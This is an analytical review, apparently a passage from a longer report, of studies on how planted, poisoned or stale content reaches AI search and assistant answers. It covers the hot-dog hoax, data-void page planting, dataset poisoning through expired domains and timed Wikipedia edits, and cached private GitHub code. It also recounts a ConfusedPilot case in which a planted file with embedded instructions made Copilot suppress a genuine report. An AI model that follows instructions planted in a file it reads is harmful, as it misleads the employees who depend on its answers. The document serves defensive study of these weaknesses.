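Germain asked several times and had other people ask too, but he gives no log of questions and times, so "within 24 hours" is an upper limit from one case. After some answers suggested the article might be a joke, he edited it to insist that it was not satire, and for a while the answers seemed to take it more seriously. If he had recorded when he made the edit and when the answers changed, he could have measured how fast a change to a page reaches an answer.

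After the BBC published his account, other journalists asked the same questions and got conflicting results. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reported that Google now answered that no prominent technology journalists were known to eat hot dogs competitively. When pressed, it mentioned a misinformation case involving a journalist it would not name. ChatGPT first offered a hypothetical ranking of other people, then called the claim unreliable and linked to the original article and the discussion of it.

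By February 23, Gemini was describing the article as satire written to test AI search, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026). But The Donut's February 24 newsletter, *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026), found that the hoax had still worked on Google's AI summaries the night before.

The companies may have corrected this particular answer, the services may have found the news coverage, or the answers may have varied from one attempt to the next. No published evidence shows which explanation is right, but a second hoax suggests that whatever changed the hot-dog answers was probably specific to them. Germain had also invented a list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, which attracted much less attention. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer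 searched for it during the conversation and Google's AI summary repeated it as fact, so Google had evidently not fixed the general weakness by then.

Coverage of the hoax reached some answers. The security writer Bruce Schneier posted *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), which discussed the hoax, at 7:01 a.m. on February 25. At 10:42 a reader left a comment quoting an answer from Grok, which identified the hoax as a hoax and listed Schneier's blog among the places that had covered it. The comment is unverified, but if the quotation is genuine, the post reached an answer less than four hours after publication. That would show how quickly coverage of a test can enter the material being tested.

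Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI service she tried still named Germain as champion. Germain told Scientific American that the main reason was probably that the BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though they said it was false. Her article had to compete with an international news story, while his test had begun with a single page on a subject no one else had written about, so her failure doesn't show that the services had become harder to fool.

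In May, Gizmodo reported that Google had extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, and that sites breaking these policies could rank lower or disappear from results. This change would have been another difference between the original experiment and a repeat later in the year.

The Fudan study's test is now partly spoiled in the same way. The paper prints the names and numbers that it used as markers, so a service asked about the invented concept today could find the paper itself. The team also described its findings to all ten companies, and six replied that they would take the results into account. Anyone repeating the work needs quite a few new invented concepts, because cite rates for the ten extra topics ranged from 0% to 58% under the same procedure. If a single new topic scored 20%, the services might have improved, or the topic's name might just be harder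 to search for.

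## Fifty-six planted pages and a 25-day wait

The Fudan team asked about its posts every day from the start. When a service left a post out of its answer on Day 3, the team couldn't tell whether the service had failed to find the post or had found it and not used it. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) at New York University Abu Dhabi tried to rule out the first possibility by waiting. They put 56 invented pages online, started asking questions only after AI crawlers had begun to visit, and then repeated the questions daily until the answers stabilized. All the main results come from the 25th day after launch.

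### One page for each question

A data void is a query for which little or no reliable material exists. The query may concern an event that has only just happened, a newly coined term, a term long out of use, a familiar idea under an unfamiliar name, or a conspiracy theory whose wording serious sources never address. The team invented about eleven harmless examples of each of the five kinds and published one page for each example. One page gave a made-up reason why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were painted red.

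Voids make attribution easier. A false figure in an answer about broadband prices could have come from any of hundreds of pages, but only one page explained the red aircraft. A model can still make things up about a void, though. Before launch, the team put 23 of its questions to ChatGPT, which denied the invented claim 17 times and discussed a related real concept six times, with unsupported claims in three of those six answers. An answer therefore counted as a success only if it linked to the planted page or repeated one of its markers or invented statistics.

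The lack of competing pages also makes the attack easier, as it did with the Fudan team's invented topics. The study's success rates therefore apply only to people who already have the attacker's term or claim in mind, perhaps from a forum post.

### Ten days before the first question

The team published its pages at three levels of what it calls visibility. It put the 20 high-visibility pages on a site more than six years old, which other sites linked to and Google indexed automatically. It put the 21 medium-visibility pages on new sites hosted by GitHub and asked Google to index them. The 15 low-visibility pages also went on new GitHub-hosted sites, but the team left crawlers to find them.

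Google indexed the high- and medium-visibility pages within 48 hours. The team needed ten days to get evidence that crawlers associated with AI services had also found the pages. This evidence comes only from the old site, because the team had no access to visitor logs for the pages on GitHub.

The ten days don't measure how long a page takes to reach an AI answer, because nobody asked the models anything in that time. A service can also find a page through another company's index before its own crawler arrives. Gemini, for example, searched through Google, which had indexed the pages by the second day. Some of the Fudan posts had appeared in answers within a day, so these pages may have been available to some models well before the questions began.

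From then on, the team questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro every day. Gemini was sometimes unavailable, and ChatGPT limited the team's accounts, so the team sent it prompts in batches of 40, an hour apart. At that rate, one round of 168 questions took at least four hours, so even the "snapshot" on day 25 was collected over several hours.

The daily rounds could have shown when each page first appeared, but the team used them only to choose the snapshot day. It took the pages offline after the experiment and doesn't report asking any questions after that, so the study doesn't show how long pages took to appear or how long they kept appearing after removal.

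### What the 80% rule guarantees

The team took its snapshot once at least 80% of the pages had the same outcome as in the previous round on each of the three models. An answer could cite the page, only list its link, or omit it. Between the last two rounds, the outcome stayed the same for 48 of the 56 pages (85.7%) on both ChatGPT and Gemini, and for 46 (82.1%) on Sonar Pro.

This guarantees that the chosen day was not drastically different from the day before, but it still allows considerable movement. Eight pages changed for ChatGPT, and if all eight had changed in the same direction, its success rate could have moved by up to 14 percentage points overnight. More likely, some pages appeared while others dropped out, and the total moved much less.

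Over the last five days, 66% to 77% of pages kept the same outcome. This is lower than the share for the last two days, as expected, because any page that is stable for five days is also stable for the last two. If every page had the same 14% chance of changing each day, only about 54% would have stayed the same for all five days (0.857⁴). The higher actual figure suggests that some pages changed repeatedly while others hardly changed.

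The pages that hardly changed probably include the 15 low-visibility ones, none of which appeared in any answer on day 25. If they were absent on day 24 too, they counted as stable only because they appeared on neither day. Stability among the other 41 pages would then be 80% for ChatGPT and Gemini (33 of 41) and 76% for Sonar Pro (31 of 41), which would have missed the threshold.

The rule also leaves out answers that used a page's content without linking to it, because the team checked for those only on the snapshot day. Similar results on two days are also weak evidence about the following month. *What Drives AI Citations?* compared how often AI search cited different pages of the same website in successive two-week periods. Within one period, 63–67% of the variation between pages was repeatable. Two weeks later, the share still in common was 47% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 22% for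 Perplexity, and after ten weeks it was 29%, 14% and zero. The study used commercial questions with many competing pages, so answers about a data void may change more slowly.

### Which pages appeared

Each of the three models answered a neutral, an excited and a sceptical version of each question, for a total of 56 × 3 × 3 = 504 answers. The planted page appeared in 156 of them, or 31%. Leaving out the low-visibility pages raises the rate to 42.3%, so the 31% depends on the mix of pages that the team chose.

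| Visibility | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| Low | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the successes (144) were citations. Of the 149 answers that cited a page or used its content, only 40 included any hedge or warning about it. Sceptical questions led to more warnings but didn't clearly reduce how often the pages appeared.

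Guerra and colleagues found no clear difference between the models, whose overall rates were 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the others. But the table shows a large difference by type of site. Gemini was the most exposed to pages on the old site and the least exposed to those on new sites, while ChatGPT showed the new-site pages slightly more often. Without Gemini, the gap between high and medium visibility shrinks from 27 points to about 8 (45% against 37%).

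The old site differed from the new ones in age, incoming links, existing pages, host and method of indexing, so nobody can say which of these mattered, as the team acknowledges. Indexing speed alone can't explain Gemini's results, because Google had indexed both groups within two days. Perhaps Google's search ranked the old site higher.

### Zero out of 135

The 15 low-visibility pages had no successes in 135 answers. Counting each answer as a separate trial gives a 95% upper limit of 2.2% on the true success rate. As in the Fudan study, though, repeated answers about the same material are not independent. Counting each page as one trial gives an upper limit of 18% on the share of such pages that would appear in at least one answer.

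Bad luck is still not a credible explanation. The published rates for individual pages show that 33 of the 41 high- and medium-visibility pages appeared at least once. If the low-visibility pages had had the same chance, the probability of all 15 failing would be (8/41)¹⁵, or about 2 in 100 billion. Something kept them out. To see what the zero can reveal about it, split the chance of success into three parts:

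chance of success = chance of being indexed × chance of retrieval once indexed × chance of appearing in the answer once retrieved

Only the last part describes whether a model resists a page it has read. If the first part is zero, the result is zero no matter how susceptible the model is. The study gives no indexing date for the low-visibility pages, which may never have been indexed.

The medium-visibility pages make this the most likely explanation. They were also on new GitHub sites but appeared in 29% of answers, and the main stated difference is that the team had asked Google to index them. The team could have tested the explanation by asking Google to index the other 15 pages after day 25 and repeating the questions. If those pages had then begun to appear, their earlier absence would have been because Google had not found them.

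The distinction matters for defence because a resistant model would protect users for as long as it stayed resistant, whereas obscurity could stop protecting them as soon as a crawler followed a link to the page.

The zero also inflates the published effect of visibility. In the study's statistical model, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) for high-visibility pages are 17.5 times the average of the three visibility levels, and the low-visibility pages pull that average far down. Medium-visibility pages have 3.43 times the average odds, so the odds for high-visibility pages are about 5 times those for medium-visibility pages (17.5 / 3.43).

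### Breaking news, three weeks later

Breaking news was the most successful of the five kinds of void. Adjusted for visibility, subject area and the other factors, its odds of success were 3.57 times the average for the five kinds, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 8.2. If the average success rate were 30%, odds 3.57 times as high would give a rate of about 60%, which is only twice the average. Without adjustment, breaking-news pages appeared in 49% of answers and the other pages in 27%.

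The team suggests that the breaking-news pages may have benefited from being recent and tied to a real event, while the loaded questions about conspiracies, which did worst, may have made the models more cautious. It presents this as a hypothesis because its analysis cannot identify the cause. The design also required the breaking-news pages, but not the others, to carry a date, an author and a place. There were only ten breaking-news pages, and their results ranged from no appearances to nine out of nine.

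By the time of the snapshot, the pages were 25 days old and the news was no longer breaking. The Abu Dhabi study has no answers from the first hours or days of a story, the period that the search fraudsters of 2010 and 2011 relied on. A planted page might do better in that period because it has less competition, or worse because crawlers haven't reached it. The one page tied to a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, appeared in just one of nine answers, which is consistent with heavy coverage crowding out planted pages.

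### Do models prefer recent documents?

AI search tends to cite fairly new pages. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that the median age of cited pages about cars was 148 to 217 days for AI answer engines, against 493 days for Google. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found a median age of 18 days for the most time-sensitive queries and 101 days for the least. By that standard, a 25-day-old page about a recent event is not especially old.

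But these figures don't show that recency caused the citations, because time-sensitive subjects have more new pages. Comparing pages within the same website removes some of this problem. *What Drives AI Citations?* made that comparison and found only a weak link between age and citations. Pages one standard deviation older than average received 5.1% fewer citations, and the effect did not hold up in every statistical check.

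The Abu Dhabi team also asked the models to look for newer discussions. This raised the number of successes from 52 to 57 out of 168, with no change for ChatGPT.

Experiments can go further by changing only a document's date. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) did this with rerankers, which reorder search results before another model reads them. Seven language models each ranked 100 passages per query. The researchers then added false dates a year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and had the models rank the dated list again. The average date of the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, and one passage moved 95 places. Larger models were generally less affected.

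That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list started with the ten oldest dates at the top, so any reshuffling, even at random, could only make the top ten newer. The published comparison doesn't include a second ranking without dates, which would have shown how much reshuffling happens anyway. The shift is also small compared with the 90 years that sorting purely by date would have produced.

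In another test, Fang and colleagues took pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They added a 1980 date to the passage a model preferred and a 2025 date to the other. Models then switched to the newer-looking passage in 9% to 25% of pairs, depending on the model. This test has a similar weakness, because it could only record switches towards the newer date.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, avoided the problem by having six models choose the better of two answers, one labelled 1950 and the other 2025, and then swapping the labels. With factual answers, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, and how often Gemini 2.0 Flash did by 13 points. With creative writing, the changes ranged from 9 points for Gemini to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku, always in favour of the newer label. Most of the models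 rarely or never mentioned the date when they explained their choice.

Each of these figures comes from 100 pairs, so it is fairly rough. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier version of the test, gave Gemini 16 points on factual answers and 4 on creative writing. The models are now old, and a gap of 75 years is much larger than the gap between any two web pages.

In *FRESCO*, An, Lee and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite. They gave 19 rerankers questions about current facts, such as who coaches a football club, with one correct passage and 50 wrong ones from Wikipedia. Of the wrong passages that the rerankers placed above the correct one, 84% to 98% were out of date. A pool of mostly old passages would produce a high figure by chance, so that range needs to be compared with the share of outdated passages among all the wrong ones. Still, even the best rerankers often failed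 to put the current passage first, although every passage carried its date.

Both findings can be true, because Fang's team changed only the dates, whereas the passages in *FRESCO* also differed in content. An and colleagues conclude that rerankers favoured older passages whose text matched the question well. A recent date may therefore decide between two similar passages without outweighing a better match. One method that explicitly rewards recency raised a standard ranking score from 62 to 78 on changing facts, but lowered it from 61 to 40 on facts that don't change.

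A page's source may matter more than its date. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models a mix of correct and misleading documents. Swapping dates between correct and outdated documents lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, while swapping website names between correct and deliberately false documents lowered it by 23.6 points. The comparison isn't exact because the two swaps used different sets of misleading documents, but the result is consistent with the advantage of the old site in Abu Dhabi.

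Hu and colleagues also included old claims republished under new dates, the trick that would benefit most from a preference for recent content. When these were combined with some fabricated documents, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell from 71% to 43%, but the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the new dates and how much from the fabrications.

The date when a system collected a page can also mislead a model. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date and an invented collection date. For one question, models had to name the team a hockey player belonged to on July 16, 2025. The older version listed Columbus, and the newer one, revised eight days before that date, listed Boston, the correct answer. Models tended to answer correctly when the newer version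 was labeled as collected on July 16 and the older one on July 17. Swapping the collection dates lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 points across 595 pages.

The models seem to have favoured whichever version's collection date matched the date in the question. They weren't simply preferring the newest date, because after the swap the correct version had the later collection date. The same thing happened when the older version's matching date was the later of the two, and accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points. An agent would face this case if it fetched an old mirror of a page today after caching a newer copy yesterday. Telling the models to ignore collection dates didn't solve the problem, though collection dates months away from the date in the question had little effect.

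More capable models did much better. On 128 of the Wikipedia pages, the swap lowered the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by at most 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. On invented records, Claude lost 14 points at its low-effort setting, but nearly all its answers still included the correct fact, and most of the loss came from longer or hedged wording. Oh and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from the models themselves or from the reasoning they do before answering. In a separate test, turning on reasoning in one open model, Qwen3.5, cut its loss from 30 points to 11.

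## Wikipedia snapshots and expired web addresses: when the copy is taken matters

A collection date shows when a system copied a page, but not whether the page was trustworthy at that moment. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines what can go wrong when a page is copied and afterwards. The paper covers the data that developers use to train models rather than the pages that agents search, but both depend on copies.

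Developers get much of their training data in one of two forms. One is a snapshot, a fixed copy of a whole collection taken over a known period, such as the Wikimedia Foundation's snapshots of Wikipedia. The other is a list of web addresses, from which each user of the dataset has to fetch the content. A snapshot can preserve a bad edit that Wikipedia's editors remove minutes later, and a listed address can start returning content that the list's makers never saw. Carlini and colleagues estimated how far an attacker could use either weakness to poison a dataset, which means planting material in it to change how models trained on it behave.

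### Addresses that change hands

Large image datasets often contain captions and web addresses but no images. The five billion images listed in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy concerns also discourage dataset makers from distributing copies. Anyone who downloads such a dataset gets whatever each address returns that day.

Owners rent their domain names. If an owner stops paying, someone else can take over the name and serve different images from the old addresses. The captions stay fixed in the list, so the new owner could pair a caption with an image that doesn't match it. This is a TOCTOU flaw in which years can pass between the check and the use.

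Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and then checked whether a company that sells domain names was offering it. The table shows six of the datasets, and its last column gives lower limits.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
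|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets were generally more exposed because their domains had had more time to expire. But COYO-700M was already exposed on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some of the first domains collected had expired by the end. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of any one of the datasets would have cost no more than $60 a year.

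Buying expired domains gives an attacker a way to tamper with a dataset only if people still download the images. To check, the team bought six expired domains per dataset and logged about 15 million requests a month. Many came from ordinary crawlers, so the team counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and little else there. For Conceptual Captions 3M, this rule reduced the count from 2,401 addresses a month to 64. Across all the datasets, the team counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with. The rule would have missed people who spread a download over several machines.

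The team answered every image request with "not found", so nobody received a false image. To test whether tampering would have worked, it trained an image model on its own altered copy of LAION-400M. For each target it replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model misclassified six of ten chosen pictures, and a safety filter flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as explicit.

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already done this by looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found no malicious cases. In Conceptual Captions 3M, the only match was a reseller's domain that returned advertisements. The result for LAION-400M is weaker evidence, because 175 million of its 408 million images had changed noticeably within about five months, and the team inspected only a few thousand domains.

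### Edits that lasted minutes

Wikipedia's editors and automated tools revert much vandalism within minutes. If the snapshot process copies an article before the revert, the vandalized version stays in that snapshot permanently, even after the live article is fixed.

An edit made at a random moment would rarely be captured in a snapshot. But Carlini and colleagues found the snapshot process so regular that an outsider could use public records to predict when it would reach a given article, with an average error of no more than about an hour. Whether an edit would last that long depends on how quickly editors revert it. The team identified reverts in 18 months of edits to English Wikipedia, up to June 2022, by looking for typical words in the editors' comments. About half of the reverts came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour and about 10% took more than a day.

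The team estimated from the two sets of timings that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. This is lower than 32% because the calculation counts an edit only if it would have stayed in place for the entire period in which the article might have been copied. The 6.5% is the average chance that an edit to an article ends up in the snapshot, so an attacker would have to edit the whole encyclopedia to alter that share of it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia's editing limits and bans would almost certainly stop an attacker long before that.

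The same calculation for 35 other languages gave a median of 8.2%, with a range from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing more regular. Some of the smallest scored very low, but only because edits were too rare to determine the copying time precisely, so those scores are weak evidence of safety.

The evidence is limited because the team made no edits to Wikipedia, for ethical reasons. They assumed that each revert undid the edit just before it, which understates the delay when the bad edit was older. The reverts also include a lot of crude vandalism, and a plausible false date or dosage would probably last longer than an insult. For both reasons, the 6.5% estimate is more likely to be too low than too high for a single careful edit.

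### What the defences cost

Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to protect snapshots. One is to copy the articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a given article will be copied. If the copying is spread over 24 hours and edits take an average of 2.5 hours to revert, an edit would be live for about a tenth of the period, and the team calculated that 89.5% of articles would be safe. The remaining 10.5% is higher than the 6.5% estimated without any defence because the 6.5% is a deliberately cautious lower limit, while the 10.5% is a simple average. A fairer starting point is the 32% of reverts that take over an hour, and on that basis random order removes about two-thirds of the risk.

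The other defence is for Wikimedia to hold each copied article for a day and apply any corrections made in that time before publishing it. By the team's figures, extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The snapshot would be a day older on release. Wikimedia would also have to count only corrections from trusted editors, or an attacker could use the waiting period to remove good text. Neither defence helps with a falsehood that no editor notices.

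The proposed defence for lists of web addresses is for their makers to publish a cryptographic hash of each image they collected. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one pixel changes the code, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. A downloader can therefore discard any image that no longer matches its published hash.

Requiring an exact hash match also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, five years after the original download, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. This check would reject 62% of the images that still exist, and many of those might only have been resized or saved in another format. More tolerant hashes accept small visual changes, but an attacker can design a false image to pass them.

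A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed, but the file may already have been bad when it was hashed. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, describes rendered copies of Wikipedia that come with a production date and a checksum, which is a code similar to a hash. A user can confirm with the checksum that a copy arrived intact, but it will also match if the copy was made while a bad edit was live.

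### Changes since the study

Six of the ten datasets now publish hashes of their images. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But three more large datasets released after the study's first version did not include hashes. When the study appeared at a security conference in 2024, the reviewers objected that its attack worked only where standard integrity checks were missing. The team replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and that makers had a reason to avoid strict ones because strict checks shrink a dataset so much.

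Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. It has since rebuilt much of its export system, apparently for other reasons. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public work tracker, gives reliability as the aim. *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, an early plan on the same tracker, called for files to appear at most two days late, which would leave little time to hold them back for corrections.

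According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2* (2026), the foundation released the new files in January 2026 and cut the snapshots to one a month. Monthly snapshots have fewer chances to include a bad edit, but each one stays the latest for longer. The new files come from a central table of page versions, which Wikimedia Phabricator describes as updated hourly and reconciled daily. The 6.5% estimate doesn't apply to the new files because it depended on how the old system worked through the articles, though that system still produces one widely used file of current articles.

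The new table may also have a timing problem. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues*, a contributor asked whether the table had been missing page deletions since a change in how the software reports them. If so, an export could include articles that Wikipedia's editors had removed.

Newer data on revert times suggest that waiting a day might catch less than the 2023 study assumed. *Spike*, a 2026 engineering inquiry on Wikimedia Phabricator, examined 467 million reverted edits across all Wikimedia sites and found that only 55% were reverted within 48 hours. Many of the later reverts were detection errors or had nothing to do with vandalism. On Wiktionary, for example, editors removed millions of old links that had become unnecessary. With a better filter and only Wikipedias included, the figure rose to 78%. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*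 (2026) suggests a similar rate for newcomers. It counted 16,381 reverted edits to articles and 12,666 reverts within 48 hours, which is 77% if both counts cover the same edits. The newcomers themselves made 1,375 of the reverts within 48 hours.

Carlini and colleagues put the figure at 90% within a day. Their 2023 study counted only reverts with recognisable comments and measured from the latest edit, both of which may favour quick reverts, so the gap doesn't show that editors have become slower. Not all the late reverts undid bad edits, either. The share of bad edits that a short delay would miss is probably between the 10% implied by the 2023 study and the 22% implied by the new data.

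Some users of the snapshots remove reverted edits themselves. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset for studying how Wikipedia's editors regulate its content, uses the full edit history of French Wikipedia up to April 2026. It leaves reverted edits out of its record of who added and deleted what, so the record contains neither the vandalism nor its removal. This works for older edits, but it misses a bad edit made just before the history ends, because any revert would appear only in a later copy.

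### From training data to an agent's copy

An agent that searches an offline copy of Wikipedia has almost the same snapshot problem. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* lists such copies as Kiwix files, alongside the files for developers. Suppose an article gives a false dosage for 20 minutes, and a copy made during that time includes the error. If an agent starts using that copy three days later and keeps it for 30 days, the attack window is 30 days, all of them after the correction. Throughout that window, the agent's citation would lead to the corrected article.

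A deliberate delay before using new edits is a bigger problem for an agent that retrieves information than for a model in training. Training takes so long that one more day hardly matters, but someone who asks about this morning's election result needs this morning's edits. An operator could accept the delay for a medical reference and refuse it for news, although unreviewed edits arrive fastest in news articles.

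Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial feed, offers both regular snapshots and single articles on demand. In January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners. An agent that requests an article on demand would get a correction on its next request, while one that relies on a snapshot would have to wait for the next update.

The study's thresholds for success don't apply to agents that retrieve pages. Based on earlier experiments, it treated 0.01% of a dataset as enough to affect a model. The British government's AI Security Institute has since reported that, in tests on language models of four sizes, as few as 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour, regardless of model or dataset size. For an agent that retrieves pages, a single document may be enough, but it affects only people whose questions bring it up. Replacing the copy removes the document,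 whereas a poisoned model may need retraining.

Training data also passes through filters that an agent's index may lack. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting comments on pages from a large public crawl. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. A planted comment would therefore remain on about 0.13% of all pages. The filters, which developers designed for training, removed most of the planted comments. A search index has to include short and badly written pages, so the risk for an agent could be considerably higher.

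According to the same study, Wikipedia makes up just 0.067% of the documents in one modern training collection. In 2018, it supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model. Even allowing for the difference between words and documents, a bad Wikipedia edit is now a much smaller share of a model's training data. A larger collection doesn't reduce an agent's exposure in the same way, because a search can give the model a single article regardless of the collection's size.

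Expired domains affect agents differently from image datasets, because an index built from a crawl holds the text itself. A change of ownership doesn't affect the index until the crawler returns. Agents are at risk when they find a page through the old text and then open the live address, or when a company keeps a list of approved sites and never checks who owns them now. Hashes could protect documents that should not change, such as a signed-off manual or a particular version of a program. On an ordinary web page, they would flag every routine update, and someone would still have to read the page to learn whether the change was harmful.

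## Copies that outlive the original: search caches, company assistants and reused answers

A system can detect that a copy no longer matches its source by comparing their hashes, but only if it does so before using the copy. Three kinds of store can supply an answer without that check. A search engine keeps cached web pages. A company's document assistant keeps an index of internal files and often a cache of them. A semantic cache keeps finished answers and reuses one when a new question looks similar enough to an old one.

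How to fix a bad copy depends on where it is stored. The owner of a web page can delete the page but not the search company's copy of it. A company can delete its own file, but the assistant's supplier may control when the index updates. A semantic cache may hold an answer that did not come from any document, so there is no original to correct.

### Private code that Copilot could still return

GitHub hosts code in project folders called repositories, which can be public or private. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes the security company's August 2024 investigation of a claim that OpenAI was exposing code from private repositories. The repository in question had once been public, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still had its pages indexed. ChatGPT, which used Bing for search, offered only invented contents based on the repository's name.

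Lasso then found one of its own repositories in Bing. Someone had briefly made it public by mistake, and GitHub now returned a "not found" error for it. ChatGPT could confirm only that the repository existed, but Microsoft's general chat assistant, Copilot, returned material from it.

To see how common this was, Lasso listed organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, then searched Bing's cache for those that GitHub no longer showed. It recovered pages from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM, PayPal and Microsoft itself. The pages contained more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets.

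Lasso counted these repositories in Bing's cache, and its report shows Copilot itself returning material from only a couple of them, although TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* reported that all of them were accessible through Copilot. The total includes both private and deleted repositories, because GitHub gives the same error for both. Lasso didn't publish the ages of the copies, but some may have been many months old, since its list went back to January 2024.

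According to Lasso, Microsoft rated the problem as low severity and called the caching acceptable, but still acted within two weeks. It removed the links to cached pages from Bing's results and closed the web address that served them. TechRadar reports that the links were gone by December 2024, but Lasso (2025) says in its press release that it warned Microsoft in November 2024 and that the restriction came in January 2025.

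After the change, people could no longer access the cache, but Copilot still could. On January 14, 2025, Lasso asked Copilot about a repository that had held a tool for bypassing the safety controls on Microsoft's AI services. The repository was no longer on GitHub, but Copilot supplied code from it. Lasso reports no later test, so its work does not show whether or when Copilot stopped returning such material.

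Stale copies caused this leak, and no attacker planted anything. Nearly all of the exposure was lag out, because a repository that was public for an hour could stay readable for as long as the copy lasted.

A deletion has to reach every copy of a page and every service that reads those copies. Where the deletion didn't reach, an expiry time on cached pages would have limited how long the content stayed exposed. Cancelling leaked keys, as Lasso recommended to the affected organisations, is a better remedy because the keys stop working even if someone still has the old page, but there is no equivalent for a leaked business plan.

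Microsoft's fix also made the study impossible to repeat, because it closed the cache that Lasso had searched. Outsiders can still question Copilot about one repository at a time, but a vague answer wouldn't prove that the copy is gone.

### Deleted files in a company's assistant

Copilot for Microsoft 365 is a separate product that answers employees' questions from their company's own files. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested what a dishonest employee could do to it. Their attacker could save a file on the company's shared drive and share it with a colleague, but had no access to the colleague's other files. Copilot does have access to those files when the colleague asks a question, so misleading Copilot let the attacker influence answers about them.

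In the team's example, a false sales report did little harm by itself, because Copilot presented it alongside the genuine report and linked to both. When the false report also contained instructions for the assistant, Copilot left out the genuine one.

The attacker could then delete the false report and still benefit from it for a while. Copilot indexes files periodically and answers from its stored copies, so it kept repeating the false figures with a link that no longer opened. The colleague could not check the file or find out who had written it. The team measured how long this lasted by asking the same question continuously until the answer changed.

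| What the owner removed | Planted file | Ordinary file |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 42 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Only the relevant text | 74 seconds | 183 seconds |

The study doesn't explain why ordinary files lingered two and a half to four times as long as planted ones.

Planted files also needed time to take effect. With 100 related files on the drive, a single false report changed the answers after 74 seconds. With 500 related files and 50 false ones, the change took nearly seven minutes. Files designed to make Copilot refuse to answer took up to 12 minutes. The delay also grew when the attacker had access to only half of the related files, from 336 to 587 seconds in one comparison, though the study does not establish why.

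These lags are so short that the attack window lasts about as long as the file does. If a false report takes 74 seconds to appear in answers and 42 seconds to disappear from them, and its author deletes it after ten minutes, the window is 600 − 74 + 42 = 568 seconds. By contrast, one AI search service was still citing the Fudan team's posts four days after their deletion.

Three minutes can still be too long for a confidential file. Suppose a manager shares one by mistake and withdraws it before anyone opens it. The manager may reasonably believe that nobody has seen it, but if Copilot has already indexed it, a colleague can get its contents by asking Copilot. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe this danger for withdrawn permissions as well as deleted files, but they timed only deleted files and deleted text.

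A brief window can also have lasting effects. If the colleague pastes the false figures into a new report, Copilot will index that report too, under the name of an honest author. Deleting the original will not remove the figures from the new report. Copilot would not write a new document from a file its owner had deleted, but a person can copy the figures from a chat answer.

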